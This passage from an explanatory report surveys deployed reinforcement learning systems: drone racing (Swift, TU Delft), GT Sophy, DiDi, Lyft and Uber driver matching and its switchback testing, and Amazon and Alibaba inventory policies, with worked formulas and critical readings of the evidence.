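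Of Swift's ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and two happened because the human flew faster. The policy received no information about the other drone. Human pilots slowed down when they had a clear lead, to reduce the risk of crashing, but Swift flew the same way whether it was ahead or behind. GT Sophy's inputs and rewards covered other cars, but its engineers still struggled to prevent collisions.

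Swift gained much of its time in tight turns. It also left the start 120 milliseconds earlier on average, which could account for about a quarter of its half-second lead. Its sensors and computer responded in 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, and it could measure acceleration, which a pilot on the ground can't feel. But its camera took 30 images a second, while the pilots' cameras took 120.

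### Abu Dhabi and later systems

Swift raced on a track where its developers could install motion capture and collect data beforehand. Kaufmann and colleagues suggested that more varied training could prepare the method for competitions where teams have limited access to the track and the drone.

In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) won such a competition in Abu Dhabi. It beat the other autonomous drones and then defeated human pilots, including former champions of the Drone Champions League, in a knockout contest. The drone had a single forward-facing camera. Its neural network, trained with RL, commanded the motors directly, so it did not need the separate flight controller in Swift's fifth step. Winning at an outside event is better evidence of adaptability than winning on a developer's own track, although a knockout contest still consists of a few short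 races.

Sony AI describes a 2025 version of GT Sophy for Gran Turismo 7 that depends less on perfect information. Its policy uses only the view from the car and motion measurements. During training, the critic still receives the exact positions of all the cars, but the finished policy doesn't need the critic. Swift's training used the same technique. The new policy finished first against 19 opponents in three test scenarios, even from last place on the grid. In one of them, it also outperformed the original GT Sophy, which represented each opponent as a single point, with no information about which way the car was facing. The camera images came from the game, so the result does not show that the policy could drive a real car.

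Sony AI has since used the technique in Ace, a table-tennis robot that trained in simulation and plays in the physical world. A 2026 paper in *Nature* describes the robot.

### Racing compared with regular service

A contest measures peak performance under fixed rules. GT Sophy and Swift were both trained for tracks known in advance, and a few minutes of racing decided the result. Regular service has different requirements, and Swift's records allow a rough comparison between the two settings.

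Swift can fail when its surroundings change, because its gate detector relies on the track looking as it did in training. A digest by NEDO, a Japanese public agency for technology development, gives the example of an overly bright room, which Swift could not handle although human pilots could. A new track would also require new measurements for the error models. The researchers also had not trained Swift to continue after a crash, as human pilots often do if their drone can still fly.

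Swift's recorded flights also don't establish its long-term reliability. It flew 483 recorded laps in one week, or roughly 45 minutes in total, which is too short to show how a drone behaves as its motors wear out or its sensors slip out of alignment. Loon's policy, by comparison, flew for nearly 3,000 hours over the Pacific.

Racing differs most from practical use in the consequences of failure. Swift lost eight of its 25 races because of collisions. In a race, a crash loses a point and perhaps a drone, so flying close to the gates is worth the risk. An inspection drone that hit something on every third flight would be useless. Its operators would choose a heavier crash penalty and accept slower flight, and Swift's results don't show how much slower it would have to fly.

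Tang and colleagues name Swift as a leading success of deep RL, alongside four-legged robots from ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics and Swiss-Mile, whose commercial products use deep RL for walking. Those products reach the top of Tang and colleagues' six-level scale, while Swift's races on one prepared track fit much lower. Flying at racing speed is arguably harder than walking, but the scale is designed to exclude difficulty.

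Tang and colleagues find that the more mature systems mostly train in a simulator and then run on the robot without further learning. This works well for walking and route-finding because the movements are fairly stable and easy to simulate, and engineers can write rewards that give frequent feedback. Real-world successes are much rarer where robots interact with people or with each other. People are difficult to simulate accurately, and trial and error around them is dangerous. Tang and colleagues also report that RL for city driving has stayed in simulation or tightly restricted settings.

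## Live experiments: matching drivers and riders at DiDi and Lyft

Ride-hailing apps have applied RL to millions of people's journeys. DiDi in China and Lyft in the United States use it to help decide which driver picks up which rider. Their systems learned from real trips instead of a simulator, and both companies tested them live in whole cities against the matching systems already in use. The gains were small in percentage terms. Lyft's engineers found measuring them the hardest part of the project, because changing one match affects which drivers are available for the next.

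### Why the nearest driver can be the wrong choice

Sending each rider the nearest free driver is the obvious rule, but it can increase total pickup time. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023), the main account of Lyft's system, gives an example. A rider requests a trip when driver A is three minutes away and driver B is two minutes away, so the rule sends B. A minute later, a second rider requests a trip five minutes from B and ten from A. Because B is taken, A has to go, and the two pickups take 12 minutes in total. Sending A to the first rider and B to the second would have taken eight.

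The rule does the most harm when drivers are scarce. The nearest driver may then be far away, and a driver on a long trip to a pickup can't serve anyone else, which makes drivers even scarcer. Economists call this cycle a "wild goose chase".

Ride-hailing companies reduce the problem by collecting requests for a few seconds and matching them as a batch. Each possible pair of rider $i$ and driver $j$ gets a weight $w_{ij}$, and a standard program called an assignment solver finds the set of pairs with the highest total:

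$$\max_a \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, a_{ij}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is 1 if the solver makes the match and 0 if it doesn't, and each rider and driver can have at most one match. The company's main decision is how to set the weights. DiDi's incumbent method used the negative of the pickup distance, so the solver minimised total pickup distance. Qin, Tang and colleagues explain in *Ride-hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning* that if the weights were fares, perhaps with the aim of raising drivers' income, the solver would serve the most expensive trips first when requests outnumbered drivers. Drivers would travel further to reach those trips, and riders who wanted short trips would wait through one batch after another.

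A batch still covers only the present few seconds, but where a trip ends affects how soon the driver finds more work. Suppose two riders are equally close and would pay the same fare, but one is going to a busy district and the other to a quiet suburb. A solver that scores matches only by distance or fare would give both riders the same score.

### How a learned value enters the match

RL supplies the missing information as a value function, an estimate of what a driver at a given place and time will earn from then on. Azagirre and colleagues give the example of two drivers who start in Oakland at 7 am. One earns \$300 before logging off and the other \$150, so the value of being in Oakland at 7 am is the average, \$225.

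The companies learn these values from the trips that drivers make. When a driver in state $s$ takes a trip with fare $r$ that lasts $d$ units of time and ends in state $s'$, the program updates its estimate for the starting point:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left[\, r + \gamma^{d} V(s') - V(s) \,\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each trip moves the estimate. The longer a trip takes, the more the update discounts the value of its destination. A driver who waits without work earns nothing, which slightly lowers the value of the place where they waited.

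The expression in the square brackets is also the matching weight, which is the fare plus the discounted value of the destination, minus the value of the driver's current location. Suppose the driver's current location is worth 15 and the discount factor for either of two trips is 0.9. The first trip has a fare of 10 and ends in a place worth 5. The second has a fare of 8 but ends in a place worth 20.

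$$10 + 0.9 \times 5 - 15 = -0.5 \qquad\qquad 8 + 0.9 \times 20 - 15 = 11$$

The second trip is much better, although it pays less. The first is slightly worse than the driver's usual prospects, so matching the driver to it has a negative weight, and in this simple form of the problem the solver leaves the driver free instead. If the driver takes the second trip and the learning rate is 0.1, the value of the starting point rises from 15 to 16.1.

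Subtracting the current value affects which driver gets a trip. If another driver is equally close to the second rider but in a place worth only 6, that match has a weight of 20. The solver selects it, and the driver with better prospects stays free for the next request.

In this arrangement, RL learns the value function and the solver chooses the matches. A single policy for the whole city would have to choose among an enormous number of driver-rider combinations, so DiDi and Lyft treat every driver as a separate learner with the same value function. The solver then prevents conflicts, such as two drivers going to the same rider. It is fast and well understood, and engineers can add business rules by adjusting the weights.

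Treating drivers separately ignores that a place worth 20 to one driver is worth less to each of fifty who arrive together. Frequent updates partly correct this, because when too many drivers wait in one place, their idle time lowers its estimated value and the solver sends fewer there.

### From a table to neural networks and back at DiDi

DiDi originally sent each request to every driver within a set distance, and the first to accept got the trip. It later grouped requests into batches and matched them to drivers by distance, and it began researching RL in 2017. The first RL version stored values in a table, with one entry for each hexagonal area of the city in each period of a few minutes. DiDi calculated the table from about a month of past trips and idle driver movements, then refreshed it every few days or weeks. After successful live tests, DiDi put this version into regular use in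 more than 20 large Chinese cities.

A table gives unreliable estimates for combinations that few drivers have visited. Adding information such as the weekday or the number of waiting riders multiplies the number of entries, and a table for one city can't be reused in another. *A Deep Value-network Based Approach for Multi-Driver Order Dispatching* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2019) replaced the table with a neural network called CVNet, which could use such information and transfer some of what it learned between cities.

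Tang, Qin and colleagues note that simply replacing a table with a neural network can make the value estimates diverge until they are useless. They penalised networks whose output changed sharply after small changes in the input. For live matching, they trained a second network that used only place and time as inputs. In live tests, CVNet raised driver income and the shares of requests answered and completed by 0.5–2%. In one city, driver income rose by 0.73%, with a reported margin of ±0.21 percentage points.

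CVNet still learned from past records, but a concert can change demand in a neighbourhood within minutes. In *Value Function is All You Need*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) therefore updated the values continuously from new trips and mixed them with CVNet's estimates at set times of day. In DiDi's simulator, this method beat the winning entries from a 2020 public competition.

The next version replaced the neural network for estimating values with a table. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a table with a single number for each area of the city and no entry for the time of day. The table accounts for time only through its updates, which a separate program makes every ten seconds. The solver runs every two seconds.

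Several small additions make this simple table workable:

- Riders and drivers may cancel, so the update weighs both outcomes by their estimated probability. If the second trip in the example has an 80% chance of completion, the target for the update is $0.8 \times (8 + 18) + 0.2 \times (0.9 \times 15) = 23.5$, compared with 26 for a certain trip.
- The program averages recent fares in each area, so that a temporary promotion doesn't make a place look permanently valuable.
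- It puts fares, changes in location value and pickup distances on a common scale from 0 to 1 before combining them, so engineers can adjust their relative importance.
- The table starts at zero, so the matching weights rely on fares more in the morning and on learned values later. In one city, tuning in the simulator reduced the weight on fares from 0.43 at the start of the day to 0.008 at the end.

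DiDi returned to a table mainly for practical reasons. The program has to evaluate every possible pair of driver and rider, and looking up a number is much faster than running a network with many inputs. DiDi could also start using the system in a new city without a large set of past trips or a separate round of training beforehand.

The evidence that the table also made better matches is weaker. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues compared three learned methods in the simulator over three days in each of three cities. Relative to distance-based matching, the new table raised driver income by 4.3%, 1.4% and 4.2%, while CVNet raised it by 2.9%, 1.5% and 3.1%. The table did better in two of the three cities, but this version of CVNet used only place and time as inputs. It lacked the live information on supply and demand that had been a main reason for building CVNet.

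### DiDi's test in five cities

DiDi tested the new table for two weeks in five cities outside China, switching between it and the existing method every three hours. The cities' names are confidential.

| City | Sample (millions) | Driver income | Share of requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4.46 | +1.98% | +0.26% |
| II | 6.08 | +1.26% | +0.68% |
| IV | 1.04 | +0.28% | +0.45% |
| V | 0.47 | −0.74% | −0.82% |
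| VI | 0.19 | +0.15% | −1.10% |
| Weighted average | | +1.34% | +0.42% |

The 1.34% average gain in income weights each city by its number of requests, and Cities I and II account for 86% of requests. If all cities are weighted equally, the average gain is 0.58%, and the share of requests completed falls slightly. The weighted average is the right measure for DiDi's total business, but a poor predictor of the gain in another city.

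Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suggest that the method does little in small cities because drivers and riders are so sparse that the nearest driver is usually the best choice. This is plausible, since drivers' relative values matter little when only one or two drivers are available. But the smallest cities also have the least data, and the paper gives no margins of error for the live results, so the losses there may be due to chance.

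Cities I and II had also been in the simulator study, which allows a comparison of simulated and live gains.

| | City I, simulated | City I, live | City II, simulated | City II, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver income | +4.28% | +1.98% | +1.36% | +1.26% |
| Requests completed | +3.57% | +0.26% | +1.64% | +0.68% |
| Requests answered | +7.08% | +0.09% | +3.46% | +0.53% |

All six gains were smaller in live use than in simulation, but all stayed positive. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues conclude that the simulator is "fairly realistic". It predicted the direction of the effects correctly, but in City I it overstated the gain in completed requests almost fourteenfold.

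The simulator's errors are only part of the explanation. The simulated version had a component that blocked matches likely to end in cancellation. The live system lacked it because it needed up-to-the-minute figures on rider and driver cancellations, which DiDi's live infrastructure could not easily supply. The live system also had to follow business rules that DiDi had tuned for the incumbent. The three-hour alternation can also hide part of a real gain.

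### Interference between riders

Technology companies usually evaluate a change with an A/B test, in which a random half of users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. This works if one user's version doesn't affect anyone else, which statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption. Real World Data Science's *Determining the best way to route drivers for ridesharing via reinforcement learning* (2022) explains that ride-hailing violates this assumption because today's matches determine where drivers will be for later riders in either group. The resulting error is known as *interference*.

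Suppose 120 riders request trips when only 100 drivers are free. A new algorithm handles 60 of the riders and finds a driver for every one, which leaves 40 drivers for the other 60 riders. The A/B test shows 60 trips against 40, an apparent improvement of 50%, but the total would have been 100 trips without the new algorithm too. Interference between the groups can also hide a real gain. If the new algorithm spreads drivers more evenly across the city, riders in both groups benefit, so the difference between the groups understates the improvement.

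A switchback experiment, like the one at BCOOLER's two sites, avoids this by giving everyone in a city the same algorithm at the same time. DiDi reverses the order of the three-hour blocks each day so that both algorithms run at every time of day. The test lasts an even number of days.

### Carry-over between blocks

Switchbacks remove interference between riders at the same moment, but one algorithm still affects the next through the drivers' locations. If the new algorithm has spent three hours moving drivers to good places, the incumbent starts its block with those drivers in position. This is called *carry-over*, and BCOOLER's engineers had the same problem when the previous controller left the water warm or cold.

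Suppose, as a simplified example, that a new algorithm would increase trips by 6% if it ran permanently. The gain builds up steadily over the first two hours after the switch and fades steadily over two hours after the switch back. In three-hour blocks, the new algorithm then shows an average gain of 4%, while the old algorithm's blocks show an average gain of 2% carried over from the new one. The measured difference is 2%, a third of the true effect. With six-hour blocks it would be 4%. If the analysts drop the first two hours of every block, they get the correct 6%.

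Carry-over can make a new algorithm look better or worse than it is. If the new algorithm used up all the well-placed drivers for quick gains, the incumbent would start with a badly distributed fleet, and a switchback would exaggerate the new algorithm's advantage. With learned values, a switchback is more likely to understate the advantage, because the method sometimes gives up income now to put drivers in better places later.

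With longer blocks, a test needs more weeks to separate the algorithm's effect from chance, because a week contains 56 three-hour blocks but only 28 six-hour ones. Qin and colleagues considered whole-day blocks at DiDi, but differences between days would then have created a separate problem.

Switchback experiments can't measure effects that take months to appear, whatever the block length. If drivers earn more, more people may start driving for the company, which would spread the extra income over more drivers. Riders who find a car more reliably may use the app more often. Both groups experience the two algorithms alternately during a switchback, so these slower responses don't show up as a difference between blocks.

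### The estimate of 5.3% after DiDi's rollout

In late December 2021, DiDi made the new table the main matching method in one large city outside China. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues could no longer alternate it with the old method there, so they used a form of difference-in-differences, comparing the city's change in performance with that of 36 nearby cities still using the old method. They estimated an improvement of about 5.3%.

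The 5.3% gain is about four times the 1.34% gain in driver income from the switchback, and Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues attribute part of the difference to long-term benefits that short blocks miss. The simplified example shows that carry-over could produce a gap of that size. However, the 5.3% refers to an undisclosed mix of performance measures, not driver income alone. It also comes from a single city over a short period that began during the holidays, and any local change at that time could have affected it. The researchers say that firm conclusions would need more time. The switchback result is more reliable, although it may well be too low.

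### Lyft's version and its month-long experiment

Lyft started its project in early 2020, when the pandemic had disrupted the usual supply and demand. Riders later returned faster than drivers in many places, so Lyft needed an algorithm that adapted quickly and worked well with too few drivers. Past records did not predict such conditions well, so the engineers chose *online* learning, which continuously updates the values using data from live trips.

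Lyft's value function is slightly more elaborate than DiDi's table. It estimates the value of a state as a weighted sum of simpler values:

$$V(s) \approx \sum_{k} w_k(s)\, v_k$$

Each $v_k$ is a number learned for a feature such as a map square, a time period or a vehicle type. The weights $w_k(s)$ are fixed in advance, with more weight on squares closer to the driver. Each trip updates every number that applies to its starting point, so a state that no driver has visited still gets a reasonable estimate from its neighbours. Azagirre and colleagues considered a neural network but judged it not transparent enough for such an important system.

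The values followed events as intended. In Miami, they matched the previous week's until New Year's Eve, rose above them while demand was high and drivers were scarce, and matched them again in the last two days of the week.

The simple model also leaves out many details of live matching. Lyft may give a driver the next rider before the current trip ends, or swap a driver to a different rider on the way to a pickup. Many drivers can provide several types of ride. An early version of the system omitted some of these details and recommended poor matches in a significant number of cases.

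In 2021 Lyft ran switchback experiments in all its cities for a month. Azagirre and colleagues illustrate the design with hourly blocks. For each pair of hours, a random draw decides which hour gets the new algorithm, and the other gets the old one. In the second week the assignments reverse, so every hour of the week gets each algorithm once. Each region has its own random draw, which prevents an event on one evening from favouring the same algorithm everywhere.

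Lyft's actual blocks had to last more than four hours, unusually long for the company, because most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch. They settled slowly because the algorithm can move drivers only by giving them trips. Even if it learns that downtown is short of drivers, it can send them there only when riders want to go there. Lyft also dropped the data from just before and just after each switch. This deals with carry-over more thoroughly than DiDi's three-hour blocks did, since Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues mention no such trimming.

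| Measure | Change with RL |
|---|---|
| Requests for which Lyft found no driver | −13% |
| Requests that riders cancelled | −3% |
| Completed rides with five-star ratings | +1% |
| Revenue | More than \$30 million a year |

Lyft introduced the system everywhere later in 2021. The first three results come directly from the switchbacks and are the strongest evidence, although the paper gives no margins of error. The revenue figure also depends on Lyft's internal models, which converted a month of alternating blocks into a yearly total. Azagirre and colleagues estimate that the system adds millions of rides a year to a network that provides hundreds of millions, an increase of roughly one percent.

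The 13% fall in requests without a driver looks much larger because it is a percentage of a smaller number. If 5% of requests had previously failed for lack of a driver, the new figure would be 4.35%. The timing probably helped too, because Lyft ran the experiment during a driver shortage, when using each driver well matters most. The gain may be smaller when drivers are plentiful.

### Effects on drivers and fairness

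Azagirre and colleagues say that drivers also benefited, but give no figure for their earnings. Kellogg Insight (2023), a magazine of Northwestern University's business school, reports a rise in drivers' earnings corresponding to the company's extra revenue. Sébastien Martin, a co-author of the Lyft paper, told the magazine that the number of people using Lyft had not increased and that the improvement came from "the fact that the drivers are better utilized". The same article calls Lyft the first documented case of a ride-hailing company using RL, but DiDi's first table was in regular use years earlier. Lyft claims only that its system was the first to learn in real time.

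DiDi did measure driver income, but only as a total. A total can rise while some drivers lose income, and none of the companies' papers shows how the gains were divided. Qin and colleagues argue that the matching weight promotes fairness because subtracting the current value favours drivers in places with poor prospects. This follows from the formula, as in the earlier example of the driver in a place worth 6, but only when there are more drivers than requests. If every driver gets a match, the solver subtracts the same total whichever matches it chooses, so the term makes no difference. Drivers also need the protection less in that case, since they all have work.

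Riders may have more reason for concern, because when two riders have the same fare and pickup distance, the solver gives priority to the one going to a more valuable place. People who live in districts with little onward demand could therefore wait longer for a ride home. Averages such as Lyft's 13% can't rule this out, and neither company has published results by neighbourhood. Both companies must have the data to break down waiting times by destination, which would show whether these riders wait longer.

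### Uber and other recent work

By January 2026, Uber was using learned values for matching in more than 400 cities. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* reports that in switchback experiments around the world, driver earnings rose 0.52% and rider cancellations fell 2.2%. The earnings increase is less than half DiDi's weighted average, but Uber tested against its own existing method in its own cities, so the comparison is weak evidence about which company's method is better.

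Uber cites DiDi's 2022 paper but made the opposite choice of value function, a deep neural network retrained weekly on past trips and idle periods. Without the idle periods, the network would not learn which destinations leave drivers waiting for work. An extra term in training pushes the network toward treating nearby places as similar, which helps where there are few trips to learn from.

The engineers judged learning in real time too risky for the stability of the service, although they are now exploring it. They check the network by comparing its predictions with the average returns that drivers later collected from similar places and times. If the predictions become less accurate, the matching system automatically gives them less weight. A simple table was therefore the best choice for DiDi in 2022, but it has not become the industry standard.

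*LLM-ODDR* (2025) proposes getting values from a large language model instead. The model scores each request on several criteria, including how many requests recently came from the destination area, and a second step checks whether the scores are reasonable. Recent demand is a much cruder guide than a learned value because it doesn't account for how many other drivers are already in the area. The language model would also have to be very fast for a service like DiDi's, which makes new matches every two seconds.

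Uber has begun to use its learned values for self-driving cars too, to match them with riders and to decide where they should wait. Qin, Zhu and Ye (2022), in *Reinforcement learning for ridesharing*, point out that human drivers can usually ignore advice about where to go next, so companies often have to pay them to follow it. A company can send a self-driving car downtown to fill a shortage without waiting for a rider who wants to go there. Waiting for such riders was the main cause of the slow response in Lyft's experiment. Uber has not published separate results for its self-driving cars.

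## Staged rollouts: inventory at Amazon and Alibaba

Reordering stock is easier for RL than ride-hailing in one respect, because a retailer's orders to its suppliers don't change how much customers want to buy. Amazon was therefore able to turn its sales records into a simulator, and it tested the resulting policy on 10,000 real products. Alibaba introduced RL in stages, and since October 2025 a single policy has managed all the products that the company itself sells on Tmall, its shopping site.

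### The reordering problem

Every few days or weeks, a retailer decides how many units of each product to order. If it orders too many, the surplus ties up money and warehouse space, and if it orders too few, it runs out and loses sales. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that only 15–23% of shoppers will delay a purchase when an item is out of stock. Deliveries take time to arrive (the *lead time*), so the retailer has to predict demand well ahead.

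The standard solution is a *base-stock* rule. The retailer sets a target for its total stock, counting units on hand and units on the way, and orders whatever is missing:

$$\text{order} = \max(\text{target} - \text{on hand} - \text{inbound},\ 0)$$

With a target of 120 units, 30 on hand and 50 inbound, it orders 40. If the units on hand and inbound already total 130, it orders nothing.

The target depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. If each missed sale costs $c_u$ and each leftover unit costs $c_o$, the best target $S$ for a single period satisfies

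$$P(\text{demand} \le S) = \frac{c_u}{c_u + c_o}$$

When a missed sale costs 9 and a leftover unit costs 1, the retailer should hold enough stock to meet demand 90% of the time. This follows from the *newsvendor* formula, named after a seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one.

A base-stock rule is the best possible policy in a simple model where customers wait for late deliveries, but it can do badly when they leave instead. Suppose two shops each have a target of 120 units and 80 units in stock or on order. One has all 80 on the shelf, while the other has an empty shelf and 80 units arriving in a week. Under the rule, both order 40. But the shop with the empty shelf can't sell anything this week, so it will still have all 80 units when the delivery comes, and it needs a smaller order. The best order therefore depends on when each delivery will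 arrive. Gijsbrechts, Boute and colleagues (2018) explain in *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Improve Inventory Management?* that the number of situations to consider grows exponentially with the lead time, which soon rules out an exact solution.

### Amazon's simulator made from records

Madeka and colleagues treat demand, lead times, prices and purchase costs as external, which means that Amazon's orders don't affect them. The rest is arithmetic. If $D_t$ is the demand in week $t$, $I_t$ the stock available, $q_t$ the order, $p_t$ the price and $c_t$ the purchase cost, the reward is

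$$R_t = p_t \min(D_t, I_t) - c_t q_t$$

and any unsold units carry over to the next week.

If demand is known, an inventory simulator can calculate the effect of a different order, without an experiment and without learning it from records. Suppose a product had 30 units in stock and 40 more arrived in a week when customers wanted 80. The shop sold all 70. If it had ordered 60 instead, it would have had 90 units, sold 80 and had 10 left. The hotel simulator that Ali and colleagues abandoned had to learn the effect of opening a valve from records, and for some rooms it learned the wrong one.

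Madeka and colleagues also prove that such records can test many policies at once. With $M$ independent products, $T$ weeks and $N$ candidate policies, the gap between a policy's average reward on the records, $\hat{J}$, and its true expected reward, $J$, satisfies

$$|J - \hat{J}| \le (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\, T \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2M}}$$

for all $N$ policies together, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest possible weekly rewards. Four times as many products halve the maximum error. The number of policies appears only inside a logarithm, so testing a thousand times as many requires only slightly more data. In a general RL problem, the data needed can grow in proportion to the number of policies. The proof assumes that products are independent, which isn't true when a holiday or a pandemic changes demand for thousands of them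 together.

### Demand that the records miss

Sales records understate demand because a shop can't sell more than it has. If 50 people want a product and the shop has 30, the record shows 30 sales. A policy that learns from this record will order 30 units and run out again.

An online shop has another source of information, since people still look at the page of a product that has sold out. Madeka and colleagues estimate demand as

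$$\tilde{D} = D_{\text{in stock}} + C \times V_{\text{out of stock}}$$

where $V_{\text{out of stock}}$ is the number of page views while the product was unavailable and $C$ is the share of views that normally lead to a purchase. Suppose a page had 600 views before the product sold out, with 30 sales, and 400 views afterwards. The normal rate is 5%, so the shop probably missed 20 sales, and the corrected demand is 50.

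This assumes that visitors to a sold-out page would have bought at the usual rate. They might not if, for instance, the same few people keep returning to see whether the product is back. Alibaba has the same gap in its records and uses the time at which the product sold out to estimate the missing demand.

### Training through the simulator

Algorithms such as PPO learn only from a simulator's outputs. They vary their actions at random and make those that preceded high rewards more likely. Amazon's method, which Madeka and colleagues call DirectBackprop, uses the simulator's equations directly. These equations are smooth enough to calculate how a slightly larger order would have changed the profit. Later papers call this training through a *differentiable simulator*.

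If the product costs 6 and sells for 10, the best adjustment in the week with a demand of 80 depends on the order. With an order of 40, one more unit would have sold and earned 4, so the program adjusts the network towards a larger order. With an order of 60, one more unit would have gone unsold and lost 6, so the program adjusts it towards a smaller one. Over many records with similar demand, these adjustments balance when the stock covers demand 40% of the time. The newsvendor formula gives the same answer, $4/(4+6)$, although nobody has given the network that formula. In a simulation of many weeks, an unsold unit may still sell later, and the calculation includes that gain. The program works backwards through all the weeks to find how each weight in the network affected the total profit.

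The method assumes that orders don't affect the external variables, but they can. A large order can get a bulk discount or exhaust a supplier's stock. Frequent stockouts may drive shoppers away for good. A retailer with too much stock may cut its price, which raises demand. Amazon treats prices as external mainly because it matches its competitors' prices, so the case for doing so is weaker for a shop that sets its own.

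Amazon's simulator also assumed that suppliers always deliver the full order, and it drew lead times from a forecast instead of the actual data. Madeka and colleagues warn that such differences could cancel out a policy's advantage. A policy that always buys extra might look wasteful in the simulator but do well in practice, because its surplus would cover short deliveries.

### Amazon's backtest and live trial

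Madeka and colleagues trained policies on two years of weekly records for 80,000 products and tested them on the last 19 weeks of the data. The table gives each method's total reward as a share of what a buyer with perfect knowledge of the future would have earned.

| Method | Share of perfect-knowledge reward |
|---|---|
| Newsvendor rule | 65.5% |
| Newsvendor rule adjusted for lead times | 74.3% |
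| SAC | 70.5% |
| A3C | 71.2% |
| Random search | 78.1% |
| Differentiable simulator | 79.3% |

Amazon's method earned 21% more than the newsvendor rule (Madeka and colleagues put it at 23%), but only 7% more than the same rule with a simple adjustment for lead times. SAC and A3C, two general-purpose RL algorithms, did worse than the adjusted rule. Training with the differentiable simulator worked well, but so did random search, which changes the network's weights at random and moves towards changes that raise the reward. Random search came within about a point of Amazon's method, and did better when the test began with the stock that Amazon had actually held.

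The live trial covered 10,000 products for 26 weeks. Amazon assigned products at random to the RL policy or to its existing newsvendor system. Products under RL had 12% less stock, with a reported margin of ±6 percentage points, and the difference in revenue was not statistically significant.

This is the strongest evidence from either company, because random assignment makes the two groups comparable and both were live at the same time. The main weakness is the revenue result, for which Madeka and colleagues give no margin of error. A few bestsellers account for much of a retailer's revenue, so revenue varies a lot between groups of products, and a small loss would be hard to detect. The groups may also have affected each other, since a shopper who finds one brand sold out may buy another from the other group.

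### Penalties for implausible orders

A neural network that orders inventory sensibly in ordinary weeks can still order absurdly in unusual ones. In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025), Amazon researchers studied this problem using weekly sales from an Ecuadorian grocery chain. They trained policies on data from 2013 that contained no Christmas, then tested them on the following years, which included several Christmases and the earthquake of April 2016.

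In one run, demand rose sharply after the earthquake and the policy began ordering more and more. It had learned reasonable orders for the stock levels that occurred in training, roughly 0 to 300 units for one product. Above that range its orders were essentially noise, so it could keep buying when the warehouse was already full, which pushed stock even further outside the training range.

Inventory theory provides a remedy. When unmet demand is lost, the best order $q$ never rises as stock $y$ rises, and it never falls by more than one unit for each extra unit of stock:

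$$-1 \le \frac{\partial q}{\partial y} \le 0$$

This holds for stock on hand and for each delivery on the way. When the network breaks such a rule, Maggiar and colleagues subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the square of the violation. If an extra unit of stock raises the order by half a unit, the penalty is 0.25 times a weight that the engineers choose.

They trained 200 policies, each on a different random sample of 1,000 products. The median reward was 2,198 without penalties and 2,200 with them, so the penalties made little difference to a typical policy. But without penalties the mean was about −735,000, because a few policies failed badly. With samples of 10,000 products, the mean without penalties was 2,232, close to the median of 2,240. The penalties are therefore most useful to a company with few records, or one whose market changes suddenly.

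Maggiar and colleagues also compared RL with base-stock rules on simulated products. With immediate delivery, where a base-stock rule is optimal, RL came within 0.5% of it. The network learned the rule's general shape from as few as three products. As the lead time rose from two periods to seven, RL's advantage over a standard base-stock rule grew from 0.8% to 5.7%, even though the rule used the true demand distribution and the network had to infer it from past sales.

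On the grocery data with immediate delivery, RL earned only 0.6–0.9% more than a system that forecast demand and then applied the newsvendor formula. That gain is far below the 21% in Amazon's backtest, though a large retailer might still value it. All of these tests were simulations, so they don't show what the penalties would do in Amazon's warehouses.

### DeepStock: building the rule into the network's output

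Alibaba had used RL for some of its products since 2020, but the old version needed a separate model, with its own inputs and hyperparameters, for each group of similar products. The system also needed a dedicated team of scientists. For much of its product range, Alibaba used a simpler method that forecast demand and then calculated an order, because a team of engineers with one or two scientists could maintain it.

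Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, describe the replacement, which uses one policy for everything. Normally, the network in such a system outputs an order. In DeepStock, it outputs coefficients that determine a stock target, and a base-stock formula converts the target into an order:

$$q = \max\left\{\mu(I,x)^{\top} f(x) - \text{tot}(I),\ 0\right\}$$

Here $I$ is the stock on hand and on the way, $\text{tot}(I)$ is its total, and $x$ is everything else known about the product, such as its lead time and upcoming promotions. The list $f(x)$ contains five numbers: recent demand, long-run demand, a short-term forecast, a long-term forecast, and a constant. The network $\mu$ outputs a coefficient for each.

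Suppose the four demand figures are 50, 40, 60 and 45, and the network outputs coefficients of 0.4, 0.5, 1.0 and 0.4, plus a constant of 2. The target is $20 + 20 + 60 + 18 + 2 = 120$. With 80 units on hand or on the way, the order is 40, as in the earlier example. For a product that sells a hundred times as much, the same coefficients and constant give a target of 11,802. One network can therefore handle both products without outputting numbers of very different sizes.

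Amazon's researchers disagree with this kind of design. Madeka and colleagues have their network output the order directly, because base-stock rules are not optimal when customers leave. Maggiar and colleagues call a built-in rule fragile, since a small change in the problem can make it wrong. These objections apply less to DeepStock than to a fixed base-stock rule. DeepStock's formula gives the learner a sensible starting point but doesn't rule out other policies, because the target can depend on the stock. For the shop with an empty shelf and 80 units a week away, the network could lower the target from 120 to 100 and order only 20.

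### Fewer tuning trials

Hyperparameter tuning was the main obstacle at Alibaba. Testing one set of values takes about 24 hours, and the company aims to retrain its policy every six weeks.

Xie and colleagues measured the effect of the built-in target on artificial data. They compared three training methods: PPO, Amazon's differentiable simulator, and DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm like the one behind GT Sophy. Without the target, DDPG had to try 17 sets of hyperparameters before it did better than the differentiable simulator, and PPO had to try 32. With the target, DDPG needed 11 and PPO needed 7. If each trial took a day, the target would shorten PPO's tuning from about a month to a week.

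Those counts come from the test in which the differentiable simulator did worst. For that test and two others, the table gives the percentage by which each method's costs exceeded the lowest possible. The first number in each pair is without the built-in target, and the second is with it.

| Artificial data | DDPG | PPO | Differentiable simulator |
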